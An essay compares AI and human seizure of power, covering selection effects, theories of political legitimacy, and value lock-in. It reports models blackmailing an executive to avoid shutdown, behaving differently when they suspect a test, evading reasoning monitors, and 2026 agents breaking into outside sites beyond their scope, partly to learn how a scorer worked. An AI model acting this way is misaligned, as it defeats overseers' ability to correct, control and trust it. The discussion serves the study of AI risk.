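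Suppose, using invented numbers, that we score how good humans' and AIs' values are, with higher scores being better. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AIs average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because we know much less about what they will value. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. The wider spread of possible AI values makes the AIs that seize power worse on average than the humans who do, even though AIs as a whole score higher.

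Davidson makes a similar argument with a graph and then corrects it. He thinks whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its long-term goals are than on how much it respects the law and other people's freedom. For an AI, this restraint includes corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In the last three rows of the table, the least restrained 1% of each group are assumed to seize power, and the correlation between restraint and good values varies from row to row.

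| Who takes power | Average score of human rulers | Average score of AI rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 0 | 1 |
| Only those whose values score below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| The least restrained 1%, if restraint is unrelated to values | 0 | 1 |
| The least restrained 1%, if the correlation is 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| The least restrained 1%, if the correlation is 0.6 | −1.6 | −3.8 |

With these numbers, if the correlation between restraint and good values is the same in humans and AIs, the AI does better only when that correlation is below about 0.19. If the correlation is higher than that in humans, it must be lower in AIs than in humans for the AI to do better. For example, if it is 0.6 in humans, it must be below about 0.33 in AIs. The correlation is probably strong in humans, since narcissism can make a person both hungry for power and unkind. Davidson thinks it may be weaker in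 AIs, because corrigibility could be unusually hard to teach for reasons that don't affect teaching good values. Several LessWrong commenters disagree, arguing that if alignment is hard in general, the same difficulty would make an AI more likely to take over and make its values worse.

This selection effect applies to takeovers. If the major powers deliberately installed a peacekeeping AI, its rule would not be a sign that its training had failed. The fair comparison would then be with a human also chosen for the job, such as an elected president. Comparing a ruler who was chosen with one who seized power favors the one who was chosen, whether that is the AI or the human.

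### Whether a human ruler would keep people alive

Critics of Davidson also argue that a takeover by an AI is much more likely to end in human extinction than a takeover by a human. Almost nobody wants everyone else dead, since most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether love, respect or, for a dictator, submission. One critic adds that a terrible regime might one day improve, while extinction is permanent.

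Another commenter replies that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Past conquerors spared people partly because they needed soldiers and workers. A ruler with advanced AI would need neither, and might prefer artificial companions who were funnier, more attractive and more loyal than real people. The critic guesses that most people would still want human company if they could get it. Extinction is probably a smaller risk under a human ruler than under an AI, but the evidence for this comes from rulers who depended on their subjects.

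One commenter suggests that a human dictator's cruelty might stay local, since few people have strong preferences about distant galaxies. Others reply that many people have firm views about how everyone should live, and that a ruler might take those galaxies' resources to prolong his own life as much as possible.

### Whether secure power would make people better

Seth Herd has a more favorable view of human rulers. In a debate with the writer cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey* (2026), he argues that giving one person or a few people control of an obedient superintelligence might be the least bad practical option. He thinks powerful people are only modestly worse in temperament than average, and that they usually care for their children and pets, attempt charitable work, and rarely torment individuals.

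Herd's more unusual claim is that "secure power probably purifies". Past rulers could lose their power and their lives, and competition for power made many of them worse. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be completely safe, could learn the truth about anything by asking, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd expects most people in that position to become better over decades or centuries. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10%, with large uncertainty.

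Herd mainly compares concentrated human control with giving powerful AI to many people. He fears that wide access would let the most vicious people use new weapons first. He doesn't claim that a human would rule better than a well-meaning AI, and he and cousin_it agree that it would be better to build an AI with good values of its own, or to build no superintelligence at all. If Herd is right, a human ruler is a stronger alternative to an AI ruler than Davidson assumes.

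Cousin_it replies that people with less power over their rulers have usually suffered more. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Both groups had the same ruler, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of power, because Leopold also profited from forced labor in the Congo and Europeans of his time widely regarded Africans as inferior. A ruler with unlimited wealth would be driven less by greed, but perhaps just as much by contempt.

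Cousin_it's other objections don't depend on the ruler being greedy. A ruler might impose a religion or ideology on everyone, or create new beings he liked better than humans. A truthful adviser would help only if the ruler wanted one, and rulers have usually preferred to hear that they are right. Another commenter adds that moral growth often comes from hardship, which this ruler could always avoid. The commenter imagines giving the same power to a three-year-old, who would then face only the challenges he asked for, and sees no reason to expect him to grow into a wise adult.

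Herd's figures also depend heavily on how much more likely malevolent people are to gain power, which nobody has measured. He guesses that less than 1% of people are malevolent toward most others, but agrees that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. If 1% of people are malevolent and each is five times as likely as anyone else to gain control, the chance of a malevolent ruler is about 5%. If each is twenty times as likely, the chance is about 17%. His upper estimate of 10% corresponds to a factor of about eleven.

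### How people behave when given power

In experiments on how small amounts of power affect people, Bendahan and colleagues (2015, *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*) let participants decide how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total, and those with more followers or more freedom in dividing the money did so more often. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

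DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found more mixed results in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful made people less self-interested if being moral was an important part of how they saw themselves, and more self-interested if it was not. This fits Herd's idea that power can bring out the good in some people, though it also suggests that power makes others worse.

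These studies measure choices about modest benefits by people who would soon return to their ordinary lives. None of the participants had secure power, which Herd considers decisive. The experiments therefore can't refute his claim, but they don't give it much support either. The historical record of autocrats has the same limitation.

### How current models behave

Early comparisons of AIs and humans used similar games. A comment on the first version of Davidson's note, reproduced in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, quotes a study in which GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than human participants. GPT-3.5 also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. It cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for humans. In another study, groups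 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate reliably, while groups of GPT-4o agents came to refuse to help one another.

All of these models are now old, and the games had nothing at stake for them, since a model has no use for the money. The contrast between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o does show that AI models differ in moral character, so the answer to Davidson's question may depend on which company's model takes over.

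In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 later models in a fictional company, where the AI could discover that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off most other ways for the model to protect itself, so the 96% figure doesn't estimate how it ordinarily behaves. But a model that was considerate in everyday conversation still did something most people would condemn.

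A newer AI model can improve on one measure of good conduct and get worse on another. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had turned off some of OpenAI's safeguards for the tests. However, Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as respecting more limits overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

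### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Real incidents followed the same pattern. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, several companies disclosed during 2026 that their AI agents had gone beyond human instructions, reached the internet and broken into outside websites. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Other OpenAI agents accessed US government sites and an Australian health database without permission.

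In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said the model had not done well enough at staying within its authorized scope or at telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

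In October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had restarted training after tightening security and cutting off internet access. On November 17 the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its models and internal systems.

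These incidents fit Davidson's worry about training for results better than they fit malice. Origo notes that OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and not to give up easily at obstacles, and that the trouble came partly from this strength. An agent can treat a missing permission as another obstacle without wishing anyone harm. As a ruler, it might treat people's objections to its plans the same way.

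The incidents are weaker evidence on whether AIs behave worse than humans, because nobody knows how often human employees would overstep their authority if they had the same skills and worked on as many tasks. OpenAI was also able to stop training and withhold the model, which nobody could do to a single ruling AI.

### Why supervised conduct is weak evidence

Humans and AIs under supervision both have reasons to behave well even if they aren't good. An army officer may obey the law because he respects it or because he fears a court-martial, and his record looks the same either way until he controls the courts. Similarly, one of Davidson's critics argues that a sufficiently capable AI would act as nicely as possible during training whatever its goals were, to earn high scores and keep its makers from changing it.

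Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI has good values, and that an AI with good values always passes a test of its conduct. If bad AIs pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises that chance to 83%. If bad AIs can behave well enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the same bad AIs pass every time. A failed test is more informative, so the 2026 incidents are stronger evidence than a similar number of polite conversations.

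Supreme power would be a new situation for any AI, and researchers can't create it to check how an AI would behave. Some people argue that an AI that plays a kind character in every relevant situation simply is kind. This is reasonable, but only for the situations people have observed.

AIs have one advantage over human candidates for power, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model through a convincing fake takeover and nobody can do this to a general. The method works only if the model believes the scenario. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was in a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

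This problem appears to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a similar score from a model that recognizes tests more often suggests alignment has worsened. Davidson's case for AIs relies partly on developers being able to monitor a model's thinking more closely than a society can monitor a person's. That advantage will shrink if models keep getting better at hiding their thinking.

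## Whether good rule by an AI would be legitimate

Even if a ruling AI always behaved well, it might still wrong people by governing them without the right to do so. In that respect, its rule could be worse than that of flawed institutions, however good its results.

### The right to rule

A ruler is legitimate if it has the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) divides this right in two. "Authority" is the moral power to give people duties by commanding them. "Legitimacy", in his narrower sense, is the moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. A state can have the power to collect taxes and run prisons without having either.

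Governing well would not give an AI the right to rule. If a stranger took over your savings and invested them better than you could, you would be richer, but you would still be entitled to demand the money back.

### Mill's good despot

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacked a common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He argued that the despot would also have to be "all-seeing", informed in detail about every branch of government in every district, or at least able to pick deputies who were. A superintelligence might be able to do this, though no human could.

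Mill grants the assumption anyway, because his main objection is to what despotism does to the people. He argues that most people think hard about public questions only if their thinking might have some effect. If a despot decides everything, they lose interest in anything beyond their private lives, and their moral feelings narrow too. Mill concludes that in an advanced country a good despot does more damage than a bad one. He thinks the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too weak in spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

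This is a claim about results, though not about laws and policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists better character among the instrumental benefits that people attribute to democracy. Mill's historical evidence is thin, since he relies on a loose contrast of Greece and Rome with supposedly stagnant "Oriental" peoples. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, reports Jason Brennan's view that studies of actual democracies have not confirmed Mill's speculation. Arneson replies that the relevant comparison is with how people would have developed under the available alternatives.

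Mill also considers a despot who chooses not to use all his power and allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Sooner or later the majority will oppose him. If he gives way, he becomes a constitutional king whom nobody can remove. If he doesn't, he must crush the opposition or face a conflict that he will eventually lose. A single ruling AI would not lose that conflict, so people would depend entirely on its willingness to give way. They would hold their freedom "on sufferance", as Mill puts it, because the AI could take it back at any time.

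Mill accepts a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator uses the power to remove obstacles to freedom. Goertzel's AI Nanny would also be temporary, but after up to 200 years it would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than back to the people.

### Domination by a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit builds his account of freedom around this dependence on a ruler's goodwill. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) draws on the Roman idea that a slave is unfree no matter how much freedom of action the master allows. For Pettit, people are free only if they can make a standard range of choices regardless of what anyone else wants them to do. Domination is exposure to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used. A single ruling AI would therefore dominate everyone, even if it were kind.

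Arneson tests this account by imagining a troll that lives under a bridge. The troll could stop people from crossing, but it is firmly disposed not to, and everyone knows this. On Pettit's account, the troll still dominates them. But Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Arneson thinks the people on the bridge would pass this test.

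The example suggests that domination without interference is a fairly mild harm. The example is less reassuring when applied to an AI, because Arneson stipulates that everyone knows the troll is harmless. People could not easily know this about an AI whose good record came from years when its makers could still switch it off.

Arneson also argues that anyone who wants to minimize domination might have to accept a dominating government if it prevented worse domination among private citizens. Suppose a person loses 5 units of freedom by living under an unchecked ruler who never interferes, and 50 by being abused. If an AI dominates everyone but nobody is abused, each person loses 5 units. If 20% of people are abused by others under an accountable government, the average loss is 10 units, so that government does better than the AI only if it gets the share below 10%. This comparison works only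 if one person's gain in freedom can offset another's loss, which many defenders of individual rights would deny.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit's paper answers, is more concerned with social equality, and objects to arrangements in which some people have power or authority over others. But as Arneson explains, Kolodny's ideal requires only that people have equal influence, and this would be true even if they all had none. If a random process that no citizen controlled made every political decision, nobody would rank above anyone else.

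An AI ruler would also leave all humans equally powerless. Whether its rule violated social equality would depend on whether the AI counted as a superior or as an impersonal process. An agent that pursues goals and gives orders looks more like a superior. But Kolodny's ideal concerns relations among members of a society, and an AI might not count as a member.

### Why knowing best is not enough

Estlund's objection would apply even to an AI that was right about everything. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should rule because they know what should be done. A doctor knows more about medicine than the patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

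Most people have never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another basis for political authority. He proposes that a justification for someone's rule must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. This standard excludes crazy or vicious people but includes many who are merely mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so Catholic doctrine could not justify coercing them. Similarly, even if an AI were right that only conscious experience matters, it would not be entitled to impose this view on people who reasonably disagreed.

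Fairness alone can't explain why democracy has authority, because tossing a coin would be just as fair and much cheaper. Estlund thinks the procedure must also tend to get things right. A proper jury verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials do better than chance. He conjectures that no nondemocratic system would serve justice better in a way acceptable from all qualified points of view. People would therefore be wrong to refuse consent to a well-run democracy, and it binds them as if they had agreed, which Estlund calls "normative consent".

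A superintelligence might refute the conjecture. When human experts claim power, one group of citizens claims to be wiser than the rest, but an AI doesn't belong to any group of citizens. If no reasonable person could doubt that the AI would govern more justly, refusing consent might be wrong, and the AI could gain authority without anyone granting it. An AI with imperfect values is unlikely to meet that standard, because reasonable people would disagree about the questions it might get wrong. Peter adds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that many political decisions concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens with diverse values normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts.

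Caplan finds Estlund's view close to circular. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that "because I know best," when true, is a much better answer to "What makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us." In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate. He denies only that knowing best is enough to make a boss legitimate. Caplan's worry becomes more serious if a ruling AI decides which points of view are qualified, because it could then dismiss its critics as unreasonable.

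### Decisions people cannot understand

Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that governments' growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He sets aside the possibility that an AI seizes power, but his argument also applies to that case.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks that when a system can coerce people, knowing its general purpose is not enough, and they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions.

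He recognizes that algorithms can bring large benefits, such as catching tax evaders, but doubts that anyone can easily keep those benefits while restoring people's understanding of the decisions. Officials who review the algorithm's decisions may be unable to follow them. If only specialists can, they become a new elite. Personal AI assistants might not help either, because people could defer to them instead.

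A superintelligence might explain its decisions much better than a tax algorithm can. But Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, counts an explanation as adequate only if it gives people a justified understanding, not just the feeling that they understand. A superintelligence could invent a persuasive story that had nothing to do with its real reasons, so people would need an independent way to check its explanations.

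Lazar thinks power must normally meet three conditions. First, it must serve justified goals. Second, those who hold it must use it within limits and by public rules, and the community must be able to challenge and ultimately replace them. Third, they must have the right to hold it, which he bases on authorization by the people they govern, typically through democratic processes. Authorization restores some equality because the powerful then depend on those they have power over. Lazar rejects the view that using power wisely is enough, but he allows that overwhelming moral stakes can sometimes justify acting without authorization.

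*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues, in reply to Danaher, that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to further violations of the public's rights. It adds that algorithms don't seem to owe the public the duties that human officials do, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. This is plausible for a program that sorts tax returns, but harder to accept for a superintelligence that understands what people are owed and decides whether to provide it.

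### The case for judging by results

Instrumentalists think people should set up whichever form of government would produce the best results by impartial moral standards. Arneson, who defends this view, stresses that a nondemocratic government doesn't have to be good, only better than anything else people could set up. An instrumentalist can still favor democracy in most modern conditions, but only because it works better there.

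Arneson imagines five strangers roped together on a dangerous mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the two novices demand an equal vote on the route. He thinks the novices have no right to a say that would make the decisions worse and endanger the others. He thinks the same holds if the stakes are lower, or if the descent takes the rest of their lives. He supposes that the novices could leave the rope without making anyone else worse off, to show that the experts' control isn't just for the novices' own good. People ruled by a single AI could not leave in this way.

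In another example, a boat sinks near a beach, and only a few sunbathers with lifeguard training can organize a rescue. The others have a duty to help, and they can fulfill it only by obeying the lifeguards. Arneson argues that people likewise have a duty to cooperate with a nondemocratic government if no other kind could protect the vulnerable. This would be a strong argument for a ruling AI if nothing else could stop cheap weapons of mass destruction.

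Arneson does not conclude that the most competent have a right to rule. Experts might make better laws and still leave people worse off, for instance if voting makes people more public-spirited. Under instrumentalism, even a superintelligence would lose its claim to power if another available arrangement would produce better results. Arneson also admits that nobody knows how to design a neutral test of moral competence, and that a test of political skill alone would pass people who would use that skill for bad ends. The makers of a ruling AI would face the same difficulty in testing whether it was fit to rule.

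Existing governments are not clearly legitimate either. Locke argued that people consent to a state by accepting its benefits, but as Estlund points out, nobody can consent without realizing it. Viehoff writes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that most theorists of political authority think no existing state has general authority over all its subjects on every issue. Elections don't guarantee equality. Arneson describes a version of mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland in which a permanent Protestant majority subordinates Catholics by law while leaving them free to vote and speak.

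Rule by an AI might be little less legitimate than rule by a government that never won a free election, but citizens of a working democracy would lose their power to remove those who govern them.

### Three ways an AI could hold power

The objections apply differently depending on how the AI came to power and whether anyone can remove it. In each case below, the AI is assumed to govern well.

| Objection | The AI seizes power | Voters elect it and can dismiss it | Voters elected it once and can no longer dismiss it |
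|---|---|---|---|
| People become passive (Mill) | Applies, unless the AI leaves them real decisions | Applies in part | Applies, unless the AI leaves them real decisions |
| The ruler dominates people (Pettit) | Applies | Answered, if they can remove it against its will | Applies |
| Knowing best is not enough (Estlund, Lazar) | Applies | Answered | Applies more as the original voters die |
| People can't understand its decisions (Danaher) | Applies | Applies, though voters can judge visible results | Applies |
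| Something else would work better (Arneson) | Depends on the results | Depends on the results | Depends on the results |

An AI that seizes power is not authorized to rule, and governing well afterward does not change that. Lazar's exception might excuse the seizure if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe, but that excuse would weaken once the danger passed. An instrumentalist could also condemn the seizure, since Arneson notes that his view allows moral limits on how people establish a government. But the instrumentalist might still tell people to cooperate with the AI once it ruled, if resisting would make things worse.

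If voters can dismiss the AI, the objections about domination and expertise no longer apply. Mill's objection still applies in part, because people who vote every few years and leave the rest to the AI may be nearly as passive as a despot's subjects. Danaher's objection also still applies, because voters would be authorizing decisions they couldn't follow. According to MINT Lab's summary of their work, Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue against using large language models for formal democratic decisions, though they think these models could strengthen public debate. Instrumentalists worry instead that voters might dismiss a good AI for an unpopular but necessary policy.

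If voters elected the AI once and can no longer dismiss it, its authorization weakens over time. If 60% voted for it, the other 40% never agreed to its rule, and after about a century almost nobody who voted would still be alive. Constitutions also outlast the people who approved them, but later generations can usually amend them. How voters lost the power to dismiss the AI also matters. If they knowingly gave it up, that choice would at least bind them more than it binds their grandchildren. If the AI abolished the next election, it seized power then, and the earlier vote does not excuse that.

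Instrumentalists see little difference between this AI and one that seized power, if both govern equally well. The original vote matters to them mainly because people may cooperate more willingly with a ruler they chose.

### Whether a dismissible AI is still a singleton

If voters can remove an AI against its will, it cannot prevent every threat to its supremacy, so it is not a single ruling AI. The world order could still be a singleton if the voters, the AI and whoever enforced the vote together formed one supreme agency. This would be a world republic with an AI as its chief executive. It could settle disputes between countries as a single ruling AI could, but the voters could make it settle them badly.

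If the AI would step down after losing a vote only because it chose to, it still rules alone and could break its promise to honor the vote. An AI therefore can't both hold supreme power and avoid Pettit's objection.

In practice, it might be hard to tell whether voters could still dismiss an AI ruler. To remove a superintelligence by force, they would need something it could not overcome, such as control of its power supply or the help of other AIs. The AI could win every election for decades while it gained control of these safeguards, and people might not find out until they tried to remove it.

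## Keeping a ruling AI's values unchanged for a very long time

If nobody can remove a ruling AI, the world's future depends on whether the AI's values stay as they were when it took power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years. They make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

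- People could store detailed values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build institutions, run by AGIs, that would pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them or the values themselves called for a stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

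These claims are about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues mostly leave aside whether anyone would choose to do it. They consider the first and third claims solid. They are less sure of the second because, although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they can't list and rule out every way an AI's values might change. They are most confident about stability for a few million years on Earth, since a civilization could last that long without any progress.

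### Why past governments changed

No government has lasted for anything like a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the main causes of past instability could disappear.

A ruler of the whole world would not face the foreign pressure that limits states today. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

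An AI also wouldn't face the succession problem that Caplan emphasizes, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. But immortality might not prolong its rule much unless other causes of instability disappeared too. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

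New technologies can favor new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end once a civilization had invented everything important. They might stop mattering sooner, because an invention is unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow a ruler that already controls nearly everything. But a new technology could still change what the ruler itself believes.

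Many governments have fallen to coups and revolutions, often because soldiers or police joined the rebels or stood aside. Loyal AI soldiers and police would not do either.

Holden Karnofsky adds two more causes in *Weak point in "most important century"*: natural events, such as changes in climate, and governments' limited ability to monitor and control what people do. Technology could reduce both. As an extreme case, he imagines digital people in a virtual environment that resets whenever some key feature changes. Of all the causes, he thinks technology is least likely to remove competition between societies, though he is far from confident in his reasoning overall.

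MacAskill defends a similar view in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always stops with the ball in one slot. Likewise, constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future. Whether change is slowing depends on whether technology will remove its causes, and Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list of those causes is complete.

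A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If the ruler had a 5% chance of failing at every stage, it would have about a 36% chance of getting through twenty stages, or about ten million years. If the chance of failure started at 5% and halved at each stage, the ruler would have about a 90% chance of never losing power.

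MacAskill is not confident that events of this kind will happen, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves only a small part of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have said about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind would preserve much more, because later generations could ask it new questions. It could be a software copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed difficult cases at length with the people whose values it was supposed to keep.

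Digital error correction would protect a ruling AI from random damage. In the simplest version, the system keeps several copies and uses the version that most of them share. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. Three copies give a wrong answer only if at least two are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which happens about once in 100,000.

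The same method protects calculations. The system runs each step on several machines and uses the most common answer as the input for the next step. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so even very long calculations remain practical.

In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one commenter estimates what it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The estimate uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory and assumes that the system stores several copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value once a day. A single unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would end up with about a million errors, but with five it would have a 99.99% chance of containing none.

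Keeping a copy of all this at each of five separate sites would guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, and would bring the total to 25 petabytes. Storing all of a civilization's data this way would be a heavy burden, but it might be necessary only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of the civilization's main decision-makers. The estimate also assumes that someone supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware for a billion years.

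Voting doesn't help when the same fault affects every copy. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared fault, such as a bug in software that all the copies use. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

| Copies | Independent errors only | With a shared fault of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.01% |

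Adding more copies can't bring the failure rate below 0.01%, the chance of the shared fault. Finnveden and colleagues say that independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor destroying every bit in a computer. Storing copies far apart protects against a meteor strike, but not against a fault that every copy contains.

Over a long enough period, even a rare shared fault is likely to occur. If the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 each year, the values have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. A 90% chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million.

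### Interpreting a stored goal

An AI can store its goal perfectly and still change how it acts on that goal. Error correction ensures a program runs correctly, but an AI that learns is supposed to change as it runs. Suppose its goal is to preserve democracy. After 10,000 years the stored definition might be intact, but most citizens might be digital minds that can split in two or merge. The AI would have to decide how many votes these minds should have, and two AIs with identical stored goals might disagree.

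How hard it is to keep an AI's values unchanged depends on how the AI holds them. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, it might be able to learn new facts without changing its goals, and protecting the file would protect the goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can shift them. If AIs are similar, learning could shift their values too. Even a separate file would have to use concepts such as "person" or "harm", and its effect could change if the AI came to understand those concepts differently.

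Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the system start a fresh copy of the original mind whenever a difficult case comes up and ask it to judge. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

A fresh copy has had no time to drift, but it also has no information about the modern world. Someone has to brief it, and the briefing could affect its verdict. If advisers told Madison that the internet was a kind of printing press, he might rule differently than if they called it a public road.

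The system would also have to distinguish an AI whose values had drifted from one that had merely learned something. Finnveden and colleagues propose three signs of drift:

- The AI's conclusions plainly contradict the values its original version clearly stated.
- A less informed version, after hearing a fair summary of the conclusions, is confident that the AI has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
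- The conclusions depend on something that the AI itself thinks should make no difference, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The second sign would often be misleading. A slaveholder in 1700 who heard a fair summary of modern moral views might have been certain that his descendants had abandoned principles that should never change, but most people today would say those descendants had learned something.

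Under this plan, most of the AIs doing the ruler's work would try to do what a central group of interpreters wanted, and ask when they were unsure, rather than interpret a complicated goal themselves. This would prevent different parts of the system from gradually adopting different values and coming into conflict. But a mistake by the interpreters would spread throughout the system, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several groups of interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on their interpretation.

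### Defenses against drift

The simplest defense is to reset AIs often. An AI that inspects power lines could start every day in the same thoroughly tested state, with no memory of the day before. This would not work for an AI that does research, because it has to think about a subject for a long time. Instead, copies of it that had spent much less time on the subject would check its work and approve each new idea or design.

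For important decisions, the system could assemble a panel of many copies of the original mind, give them different summaries of the facts, present the arguments in different orders, and let them debate. If the verdict depended on how the copies were briefed, their disagreement would reveal it. A majority vote could also cancel out random changes in individual copies. But a panel, like the copies in the table, can't remove a flaw that every copy had from the beginning.

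The AIs could also test one another in simulated emergencies. AI developers already run tests like this, but recent models have become better at recognizing them. Finnveden and colleagues think AIs would have less trouble with this when testing copies of themselves, because a tester at least as capable as the AI being tested would notice any clue that it was a test. That advantage disappears if the system keeps building smarter versions of itself, as a superintelligence might. Finnveden and colleagues suggest improving the AIs only slightly at a time and checking each new version with several testers that have more computing power.

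Some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, nobody can factor certain very large numbers, but anyone who sees the factors can easily check them. An AI could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of such a number, and no test would reveal this. The system could supervise AIs closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or read their internal computations to see what they intended. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make the necessary sacrifices could develop AIs it understood this well, though they are quite uncertain.

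The most extreme defense is to limit what the AIs may think about. If some argument repeatedly led AIs to reject their original values, the system could use weaker AIs to recognize the argument and keep the others away from it. It could also ban moral philosophy, or stop technological progress so that fewer new questions arose. But stopping progress before the civilization was able to leave Earth could eventually be fatal, because complex life there will probably die out in one or two billion years.

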